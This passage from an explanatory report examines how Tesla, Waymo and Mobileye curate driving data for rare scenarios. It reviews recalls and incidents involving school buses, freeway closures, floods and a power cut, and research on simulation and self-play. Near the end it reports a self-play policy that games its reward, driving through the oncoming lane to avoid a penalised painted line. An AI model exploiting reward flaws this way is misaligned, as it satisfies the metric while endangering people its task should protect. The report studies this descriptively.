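Tesla restricted who could see the pedestrian clips but may still have used them in training, and a special team may have given them more attention than other clips. A low priority for speeding could mean that Tesla left speeding clips in the training set, or that it only recorded the problem. Nobody told Reuters how many clips of any kind the company kept or discarded.

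Outside attention influenced what Tesla staff worked on. One project began after a social media video showed sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch, blinding a camera and shutting down FSD. Another followed news reports about Teslas failing to stop at railway crossings. Both problems were real and worth responding to, but Tesla's own triggers and labellers have to find the failures that nobody films or reports.

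Selecting a scenario does not guarantee that the system will handle it well. Tesla had assigned teams to school buses, but former employees said that FSD had continued in recent months to have trouble stopping for buses that were loading or unloading students. Activists had been publicising this failure since at least 2023, when they showed it in a Super Bowl advertisement. Tesla may have had too few good examples, or the network may have failed to learn from the ones it had.

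Recordings of failures are also harder to learn from than recordings of good driving. Two former employees saw clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks and the driver took over at the last second. Such a clip shows engineers what went wrong, but a policy that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last second. It needs an example of slowing down in time, either from another driver or from an edited version of the recording.

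Some of the most intensive work covered very small areas. Before Musk presented Tesla's Cybercab at a film studio in October 2024, staff tested the prototypes on the route every night for weeks, and labellers spent hundreds of hours annotating kerbs and road markings. Tesla also filmed and annotated the streets of its robotaxi zone in Austin for months before the launch. In the six months before that launch, Tesla doubled its labelling staff in Utah to about 300, and the department worked mainly on making the launch go smoothly.

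One former employee said that Tesla had trained a car for a restricted zone and "you can't get creative outside of that". Waymo also maps a city before it launches there. The former employee's claim may be too strong, because some of what Tesla's car learned in the zone probably helps it elsewhere. But good driving in Austin is weak evidence of how the same software would drive in a town that no labeller has studied.

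Two large screens in the Utah office showed how far cars went between driver interventions. A former employee said the distance went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Some behaviours got better with each update and others got worse. Changes in the training data could cause this, but so could other changes to the software or customers using it on different roads.

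Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions. Labellers also spend much of their time on failures, so their impressions can't show how often FSD fails. Their accounts are better evidence of what Tesla's staff worked on, because several people described the same projects.

### Waymo's demonstrations

Tesla chooses good clips from millions of ordinary drivers. For Waymo's scaling study, Baniodeh and colleagues instead used only recordings in which Waymo's safety drivers were driving, and excluded all semi-autonomous and fully autonomous miles "as a quality measure". They sampled nearly 6 million separate runs and cut them into 59.8 million 30-second segments, about ten per run.

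This choice avoids much of the stop-sign problem, since professional test drivers probably stop far more often than Tesla's customers do. It may also preserve justified exceptions. If a safety driver crosses a red light to let an ambulance through, the clip qualifies because of who was driving, and stays in unless a later filter removes it. However, this choice yields much less data, recorded in places and at times that Waymo chose. Careful drivers also get into fewer dangerous situations, so their recordings contain fewer examples of getting out of them.

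Baniodeh and colleagues later applied "simple filtering and deduplication" to make sure the data were "valid, interesting and diverse". They don't define "interesting" or say how many segments they removed. They list construction zones, road closures and emergency vehicles among the situations in the data, but don't say how often any of them appears. The dataset's average speed, about 12.5 miles an hour, suggests slow city traffic and a lot of waiting, but doesn't show whether any of that waiting was behind school buses.

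The study's dataset also doesn't describe what Waymo trains its robotaxis on today. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company used to rely heavily on manual driving but now has far more autonomous mileage, which it uses to improve the software. A policy trained to copy this autonomous driving directly would also learn the software's existing mistakes, so Waymo needs a way to find poor driving and replace it with something better.

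### The Critic

Waymo does this with an AI system it calls the Critic. The process has five steps:

1. The Critic flags driving that could have been better in recordings from driverless cars.
2. Waymo generates improved versions of what the car should have done, which become training data.
3. It tests the retrained software in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
4. Its safety process decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
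5. Waymo releases the new software to its cars.

A large version of the Critic analyses driving and produces signals for training a smaller one, which is efficient enough to run on huge numbers of recordings. Waymo says that the Critic evaluates millions of road miles a week for safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Feedback from riders and local communities also reveals problems to investigate.

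The Critic therefore selects data as well as evaluating driving. If it rates a drive past a stopped school bus as normal, the recording may never reach an engineer or produce a corrected example. Waymo says that without a good Critic, its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But it says the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all build on the same underlying model. If that model can't distinguish an extended stop arm from a folded one, the car may pass the bus and the Critic may rate the drive as normal. Training each system separately for its task should reduce this risk, but Waymo has not published how often the driving software and the Critic make the same mistake.

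Rider and community reports could help measure what the Critic misses. Suppose the Critic finds 80 cases of some problem and people report 40, of which 20 are also on the Critic's list. The Critic has then found half of the reported cases. If reported cases are no easier or harder for it to find than others, it has probably found about half of all cases, so the true total is around 160. But people mostly report what annoys or frightens them, so they may not report a car with no riders that passes a school bus without incident.

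### What no company appears to publish

Tesla publishes its total FSD mileage, how much of it was in cities, and a collision rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and detailed crash comparisons. None of this describes what the companies train on. Mobileye says it has millions of hours of indexed driving from different countries, but it doesn't say how much of it shows any given scenario.

In 2025 Tesla was more specific and listed 16 scenarios, which Notebookcheck reproduces in *Tesla reveals how it trains FSD for edge cases*. They include a child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, a door opening as the car overtakes, and a dropped traffic cone. Most are sudden physical conflicts. The list doesn't include school buses, emergency vehicles or police officers directing traffic, but it contains only examples, and Tesla may train on many others. The list also omits how many clips of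 each scenario Tesla has and how well the software handles them.

None of the three companies appears to publish retention rates by scenario, its filtering rules, or the results of checking what its filters discarded. Without these, outsiders can't use mileage to estimate how many training examples a company has of a given situation. Suppose cars come up behind a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles. A fleet that drives 10 billion miles and keeps 0.1% of these encounters ends up with 1,000 clips, fewer than the 1,500 kept by a fleet that drives 300 million miles and keeps 5%.

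Retention rates would not be enough either, because the remaining clips may mostly show drivers responding wrongly, as Tesla's stop-sign recordings apparently did. Outsiders would also need to know what the drivers in those clips did and how often the trained policy fails in the scenario they show.

Outsiders also can't infer what data a developer collected or selected from how its car behaves. If a robotaxi fails to stop for a school bus, its fleet may never have recorded the situation, a filter may have removed the clips, or the network may not have learned from them. If it does stop, it may have learned a general rule, or labellers may have prepared it for that particular street.

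## What incidents on the road show

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's training data, but they can read about its cars' mistakes. In the United States, a company that recalls a vehicle must describe the defect to NHTSA. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, investigates selected incidents and makes recommendations.

Four questions help to judge whether an incident says anything about training data:

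1. Do investigators or the company give a cause?
2. Did the training data contain the scenario, with drivers responding correctly?
3. Did the fix change the data, the rules, the maps or the places where the car may drive?
4. Did the failure happen again after the fix?

Public documents often answer the first and third questions but almost never the second. The type of fix is only indirect evidence of what caused the failure. Even if the cause was missing examples, engineers may write a rule because that is quicker than collecting examples.

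### A car that didn't expect jaywalkers

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path.

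The NTSB also found that Uber's software was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians. More recordings might have helped the car classify a person with a bicycle, but they would not have changed this design. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

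The Tempe crash is an unusually clear case because engineers had written the relevant behaviour into the software. Tesla's engineers had done the same with the rolling stops that led to a recall in 2022. When a network learns its behaviour from recordings, investigators may not find that behaviour specified anywhere in the design.

### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025, after media reports about a car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimates that 2,000 vehicles had the software in question. Waymo said the Atlanta car approached from an angle where the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to a Reuters report quoted by The Autopian.

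The recall that followed in December concerned a different problem. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo said that a software release in August 2025 had changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path. The feature had existed before the release without causing this behaviour.

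The cars had already responded to the bus, so this cause is not a shortage of school buses in the training data. The data used to train the new prediction method may have had gaps, but Waymo's report doesn't mention any.

The explanation also covers only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, the last on 14 November. The Austin school district counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and about 20 of those happened before 11 December. So at least eight have no published explanation, although some may not have led to a citation.

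| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributes to the defect |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports five violations since 5 November |
| Early December | The district offers buses and a car park for tests |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |
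| 11, 13 and 19 December | Three more violations in Austin |
| 12 January 2026 | Another violation in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

The five violations reported on 20 November are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. The four later ones happened after Waymo had updated every car.

The December tests are the only clear sign of targeted data collection in this case. The district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that "another two or three violations" followed. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, Waymo called the session a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*,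 2026).

The data may have been useful despite those later violations. In January Waymo said it was still reviewing what it had learned, so it may not yet have used the recordings to update its software. Seven buses in a car park could provide examples of different lights and stop arms, but few examples of the traffic, viewing angles and children that a car encounters on a real school run.

The violation on 12 January had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus and was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also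 passed the bus.

The car had stopped correctly, but the remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Better training data might still have helped if it had enabled the car to handle the situation without remote help. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Did the school-bus problem go away?

NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to the Reuters report *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). But Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

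If that is right, something probably improved. After the update was complete, Austin recorded at least four violations in about six school weeks. At that rate, it would have recorded about 13 in the 20 or so school weeks between March and early November, and the chance of recording none would be negligible. The improvement could have come from new training data, a new rule, better remote assistance or fewer trips near school buses. Waymo had rejected the district's request to stop operating while school buses were running, but it may have changed its routes.

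Citations also depend on whether cameras record the violations. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that the recorded violations are probably "the tip of an iceberg", because many other places have no school bus cameras.

Human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses too. Austin police had issued more than 7,000 violations by January, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the total. Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers if they accounted for less than 0.3% of encounters with stopped buses, but nobody has published the number of encounters.

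Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of the school district's police compared Waymo with individual drivers. About 98% of people who received one violation did not receive a second in the same semester, whereas Waymo received 24. This comparison isn't quite fair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. But all of Waymo's cars run the same software, so a citation for one should lead to a change in all of them.

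Incidents near schools can point to different weaknesses. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing her minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) notes that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, which raises the question of whether the car should have been going more slowly. Even if its training data had contained thousands of school streets, the car might still have had too little time to brake once the child appeared.

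### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones looks more like a gap in the data. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, lists 13 events. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

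Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Training examples of closures could help with the first problem, but fixing the second requires the software to weigh two known dangers correctly.

The dataset for Waymo's scaling study included construction zones, but its low average speed suggests that it contained far more driving on city streets than on freeways. A developer could have thousands of clips labelled "construction" and still have very few that show a closed freeway ramp. This explanation is plausible but undocumented, and Waymo may have trained its robotaxis on other data.

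The 13 events happened on only three days. If the seven cars on 18 May met the same closure, their seven recordings show only one arrangement of cones. Correcting how the cars handle that arrangement would not necessarily help them with the next one.

Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car may be in one. It also made operational changes to keep cars away from planned closures. It began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, but on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November because of "recurring incursions", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis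 from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

The recurrence shows that the June fix was incomplete. It's unclear whether the cars needed more examples, because Waymo has not said how it improved recognition or why the November failures occurred. Waymo says a separate onboard system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This check can keep a car out of a closed lane only if the car's software has identified the lane as closed.

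Flooded roads caused another recall in 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which again gives the company's account.

The car had detected the hazard, so more pictures of water would not have been enough. It needed to stop, but most water on a road is shallow, and most recordings probably show drivers slowing down and going through it. A policy trained on such recordings could learn to do the same in a flood. Waymo doesn't say whether this happened, and the decision to continue may have come from another part of the software.

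Waymo's first fix used weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. This narrowed the operational design domain while Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, but didn't change the data or how the car drove. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The restrictions may have missed those streets because the recall concerned faster roads, or because water collected where Waymo had not expected it.

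### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the streets. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The company said they handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

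The cars could handle a single dark signal, but sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant that its choice was safe. Smart Cities Dive reports that during the power cut, Waymo received too many of these requests to answer them quickly enough. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the cut affected mobile phone networks, through which the cars contact remote staff.

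A hypothetical example shows how quickly requests for help can pile up. Suppose 500 cars each reach a dark signal every four minutes and ask for help at 5% of them, or about six requests a minute in total. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, three or four assistants can keep up. If a slow network stretches each answer to three minutes, the company needs about 19. With only ten, close to 90 cars would be waiting after half an hour.

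This failure depended on how many cars requested help at once and how many remote staff were available to respond, so recordings of one car at one dark traffic signal can't reveal it. Each recording could show the car sending a reasonable request and then driving correctly. Waymo could have discovered the problem by simulating a power cut with the whole fleet and its remote staff.

The 7,000 successes don't give a failure rate, because Waymo didn't say how many signals its cars got stuck at. Even a 1% failure rate would have left about 70 cars stopped, some of them in front of others.

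During the power cut, Waymo had its cars pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in groups. It then announced an update to give cars more information about regional outages. The update should reduce unnecessary queries from the cars, but only another large outage would test it properly. Axios points out that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or fire, when mobile networks may also fail.

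### Tesla's red lights and lanes

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 in October 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. The alleged violations include running red lights, entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic, and going straight from lanes marked for turning. NHTSA later added railway crossings to its definition of the alleged defect.

In December, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The letter cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. These 80 items may include several reports of the same event, and they surely miss most violations, because a driver who brakes in time has little reason to file a complaint. We therefore can't calculate a failure rate from them, even though Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles.

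NHTSA asked for a timeline of every alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to report how the software classified each signal, sign and lane marking, whether the classification was accurate and whether it conflicted with map data, along with the car's planned action. With this information, NHTSA could tell whether a car ran a red light because the software classified it as green or despite classifying it correctly.

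The scenarios in the complaints are mostly common. Tesla certainly has recordings of red lights and turning lanes, so any missing data would have to involve unusual combinations, such as a signal that applies only to the next lane. The recordings may instead contain the wrong response, as with Tesla's stop signs. The complaints describe only what the car did, so they can't show which explanation is right.

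NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to PE25012, its investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. A Turkish news report, *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı*, says that this investigation covers 2.9 million cars. PE25012 is easily confused with another investigation of FSD, which concerns poor visibility and which NHTSA expanded to 3.2 million cars in March 2026.

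### How a good record can hide a repeatable failure

Waymo's overall record is good. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its latest published total is 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026.

Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. The benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo adjusts it for the areas where its cars operate and for unreported injury crashes. It counts its own crashes whether or not its car was at fault.

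These choices are reasonable, but they affect the result. For example, a larger adjustment for unreported crashes makes human drivers look worse. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that a robotaxi drives better than a careful person. Waymo does the calculation itself, although it publishes data that others can check.

Some criticism of Waymo's record relies on crash counts, which are weaker evidence than crash rates because they don't account for mileage. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November, but Waymo runs by far the largest driverless service in the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in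 a year as the fleet grew. The newspaper also analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

The school-bus violations barely affect this record. Clubic reports that Waymo claims to have avoided 841 injuries in 271 million miles. If the 82% reduction applies to the same injuries, human drivers would have caused about 1,026, and Waymo's cars were involved in about 185. The 24 violations in Austin injured nobody. If one of the cars had hit a child, the 185 injuries would have risen by about 0.5%.

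Crash statistics will probably never show whether robotaxis are safe around school buses, so regulators have to count violations instead. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so that is about one death per 800 billion miles. Even a fleet 100 times as dangerous as human drivers in this respect would have less than a 4% chance of causing such a death in 300 million miles.

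When parents complained about how its vehicles behaved around school buses, Waymo replied that the vehicles had "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians compared to human benchmarks". That may well be true, and it is important, but it doesn't address the complaint, because a car can be much better than people at noticing a pedestrian and still misjudge when it may pass a bus.

Waymo's low crash rate is also little evidence of how its cars handle closed freeway lanes at 60 miles an hour. Waymo opened its freeway service to customers only about a year before the ban, so most of its 271 million miles were probably on slower streets.

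### Tracing a failure to the training data

| Case | Published cause | What changed | Did it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Software made no allowance for jaywalkers; operator not watching | Software design | Not known |
| School buses | Wrong priority in 12 citations; wrong remote answer in another case | Software; possibly training data | Yes, but no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
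| Freeway closures | Missed closures, wrong priorities or both | Software and operations | Yes |
| Flooded roads | Car slowed but did not stop | Weather limits and maps | Cars entered other flooded streets |
| Power cut | Too many requests for help | Information about outages | Not known |
| Tesla's signals and lanes | None | Not known | Not known |

None of these public accounts includes the number of training clips that showed the scenario or describes what the drivers in them did. Missing data could still explain the incidents at freeway closures and on flooded roads, and some of the school-bus violations, but it is a poor explanation for the incidents during the power cut and the 12 citations that Waymo traced to a software change.

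Incidents are more useful for disproving claims of coverage than for confirming them. If a developer says its cars can handle school buses, a few videos are enough to show that they sometimes can't. But a period without incidents proves little unless the developer also says how often its cars encountered school buses. Some incidents are also more likely to be recorded than others, since a bus with cameras captures violations that nobody would notice on a bus without them.

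After a failure, a developer could test whether too few training examples were the cause. It would first count the clips of the scenario in its recordings and in the training set, to see whether the fleet had missed the scenario or curation had removed it. It would then retrain the same network, changing only the number of correct examples, and test both versions in a reconstruction of the incident and in other examples of the scenario. If only the retrained version drove correctly, a shortage of examples would be a convincing explanation. Regulators could request these results along with the vehicle logs and software versions that NHTSA already demands.

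## Supplying rare scenarios by search, simulation and other training

If a car fails because its training data had too few examples of a scenario, its developer can wait for the fleet to record more, which may take years. Developers have also tried searching old recordings more thoroughly, generating new ones, training the driving policy in simulation, and training it on written reasons for actions as well as the actions themselves. Some add checks outside the policy, which can prevent a crash without improving the policy.

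### Searching for the worst scenario

Mobileye's approach starts from a training objective that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call scenario boosting. It adapts boosting, an older technique that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. In the limit, boosting minimises the largest loss on any single example. This works badly on driving data, because one mislabelled clip can produce a large loss that no correct policy could remove. Boosting is also limited to the clips already in the training set.

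Scenario boosting looks for the worst scenario instead of the worst clip:

min_θ max_{s ∈ S} E_{(x, y) ∼ G(s)} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and S is a set of named scenarios. G(s) supplies variations of scenario s, each with an input x and a correct output y. The network's output is f_θ(x), ℓ is the loss on one variation, and E averages that loss over the variations. Training adjusts θ to improve the network on whichever scenario has the highest average loss.

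A scenario's frequency no longer matters. Failing on every fallen motorcyclist added only 0.00001 to the average loss in the earlier example, but here it counts as a loss of 10. Training concentrates on that scenario until another has a higher loss, so noise from routine clips can't mask it. Averaging over a scenario's variations limits the effect of wrong labels. If one of 200 variations has a wrong label and a loss of 10, and the others each have a loss of 0.01, the average is only about 0.06.

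Mobileye built an AI agent called Meteor to find these scenarios. It works in a loop:

1. Meteor examines the current model's failures on the training set and proposes a cause. In one example, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognise a person.
2. It turns this hypothesis into searches, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", and retrieves matching clips from millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, has already given each clip a description of about 120 words and scores for qualities such as rarity and visibility.
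3. It runs the current model on the retrieved clips. If the loss is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis.
4. The clips go into training, and the loop starts again with the retrained model.

Neither Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua nor Mobileye's product announcement gives performance figures. We don't know how many scenarios Meteor has found, how much the errors on them fell, or whether any car drives better as a result.

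A scenario also needs a name before Meteor can search for it. Meteor proposes the names itself, which is an advantage over triggers, since engineers can design those only for scenarios they have already thought of. But Meteor can name only what its vision-language model can distinguish, and that model may describe a school bus in the same words whether its stop arm is extended or folded.

A search that starts from the model's failures on the training set also misses some situations. If a filter has removed every clip of a driver crossing a red light to let an ambulance pass, the model can't fail on those clips, so no search starts. The same happens if the recorded drivers passed a stopped school bus and the policy copies them, because its loss on those clips is low.

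The test in the third step can also accept weaknesses that don't exist. If Meteor tested 10,000 false hypotheses and had a 5% chance of accepting each, it would accept about 500 of them. And some real weaknesses can't be fixed with more data. Pedestrians in thick fog might remain the worst scenario however many clips the model trains on, for the reason Jiang and colleagues gave when they separated hard objects from rare ones. A developer would have to estimate the lowest achievable loss for each scenario and concentrate on the scenarios where the model's loss is furthest above it.

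Mobileye says that Meteor does not pursue "black swan" events, combinations of conditions so unusual that they will essentially never recur. Ignoring any one such event is sensible, but in Koopman's hard world these events make up nearly all the surprises.

### Generating scenes that no car recorded

When Meteor finds only a handful of real examples, Mobileye can use Genario, a simulator that generates photorealistic variations of a failure. It can move an obstacle, change the road layout, or turn a sunny day into a snowy night. Mobileye gives no results for Genario either. Most of its published examples concern recognising people and obstacles, where the correct label is available because the generator placed the object in the scene. For a driving decision, someone also has to supply the right response.

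Waymo (2026) introduced a more general generator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos to generate interactive scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

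Waymo says that most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings, while Genie 3's training lets Waymo explore situations its fleet never observed. Elephants may be missing from Waymo's recordings, but they are common in the world's videos, so the model can learn how they look and move. Ordinary videos contain no lidar measurements, however, so the model has to infer how an elephant reflects laser light from how other objects do. If something is missing from both the videos and the recordings, the model can only recombine what it has learned, and engineers have no real example to check the result against.

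A realistic generated flood doesn't show what the car should do, so someone still has to decide at what depth it should stop. Two months after Waymo published its generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Waymo hasn't said whether it had used generated floods to train its driving software.

Waymo gives no measurements of how the World Model affects its cars' driving. Its announcement describes simulating rare events mainly as a way to prepare the software and to make safety tests more rigorous. *DriveVLA-W0* instead used image prediction to give networks more to learn from recordings they already had.

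The World Model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how a similar conversion affects driving. Many rare events exist only as video from one front camera, but driving models often need several views. The OpenLongTail software estimates the car's path from the video and generates the missing side and rear views.

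They fine-tuned Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA model that plans a path from camera images, on the converted videos, then tested its driving in simulations of 53 rare events. The simulator reconstructs its scenes from real recordings, so the model was not simply tested on images from the generator that supplied its training views. The score is higher when the car drives further between failures.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Score | Collision rate |
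|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips and rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips and rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events from Waymo's public dataset | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The 10,000 random clips account for 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise, if the second row shows the effect of those clips alone, as it apparently does. Most of the model's initial failures therefore probably had little to do with missing rare events. Adding the rare events raised the score by a further 0.032 with generated side views and 0.048 with real ones. The collision rates match counts out of 17 or 18, so the fall from 11.1% to zero may represent two collisions.

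Adding Waymo's rare events left the average score unchanged. The model did better around cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks, but its score at complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's rare clips included 62 in which a worker or police officer directed traffic, while the Waymo clips had none. This difference could explain the fall, but the test was so small that chance could also explain it. The absence of such clips from the Waymo data still shows that a dataset of rare events can lack a particular rare scenario entirely.

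The generated views are also only rough. On scenes the generator had not seen, a typical pixel differed from the real image by 22–26% of the full brightness range. More importantly, the generator can't reproduce a cyclist who never appears in the front camera. If the recorded driver braked for that cyclist, the converted clip may show a car braking beside an empty cycle lane. OpenLongTail can only convert events that somebody has filmed, so it widens the supply of recorded events without creating new ones.

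### Learning by trial and error

A policy that practises in simulation can learn from mistakes that no recorded driver made. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Waymo in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, using more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco. They trained a policy to maximise R + λI, where R is its expected reward in simulation, I measures how likely it is to choose the recorded driver's actions, and λ sets the balance between the two. The reward was only a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road.

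They used Bronstein and colleagues' difficulty score to pick the hardest 10% of the recordings for training and the hardest 1% of a separate set for testing. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
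| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation on the hardest segments, but did no better across all segments together. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have missed the benefit. The car may have failed less partly because it drove more cautiously, since it covered only 88% of the human driver's distance. But Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress let the car go further without making it much less safe.

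The penalty also helped more than selecting data did. A cloned policy trained on all the recordings failed on 9.74% of the hardest segments. Training on only the hardest tenth of the recordings reduced this to 5.79%, while training on all of them and adding reinforcement learning reduced it to 3.72%.

Other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. The researchers reviewed 40 failures of the combined policy and found that in 15, a replayed road user had hit the car because the car was no longer where it had been in the recording. For closed-loop imitation, this happened in 6 of 40. The true benefit could therefore be larger than the table shows. But every situation still came from a recording, and the reward covered only collisions and road edges, so it would not have penalized the policy for driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

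Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy without any recordings of human driving. In their simulator, GigaFlow, copies of the same policy control all the road users, an approach called self-play. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles) in training. A single machine with eight graphics processors can simulate 42 years of driving in an hour.

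*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that its policy beat the previous best results on recorded real-world scenarios with human drivers. In simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

GigaFlow bears on the claim that recorded data alone is enough, because its policy learned to avoid collisions and negotiate with other traffic without any recordings of human drivers. So recordings aren't the only source of those skills. Volume still mattered, because the policy needed about a billion miles of simulated practice. But those miles cost far less than real ones and could include dangerous situations without anyone being hurt.

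*Pictura* (2026) points out that policies trained this way receive exact information about their surroundings that hardly any sensors on a car could supply. The GigaFlow policy therefore never had to recognise a stop arm through a wet windscreen, and a real car would still need sensor data to learn to do so. According to *SHRED* (2026), GigaFlow's pedestrians and cyclists followed the same equations of motion as its cars, which makes them poor models of a child darting into the road.

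### What the simulator doesn't reward

A later attempt to follow GigaFlow's approach shows how much the results depend on the reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each network was about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's and trained for 8–10 days on one graphics processor. On a set of test routes in the CARLA simulator, they scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for GigaFlow.

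The better of the two at completing routes was about as good as GigaFlow at avoiding other road users, but it broke many traffic rules. Of 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed, about 84% probably happened because CARLA defines a violation differently from their own simulator. In the rest, the car drove through the oncoming lane to get round a red line painted across its own lane, because their simulator penalised it only for crossing the line.

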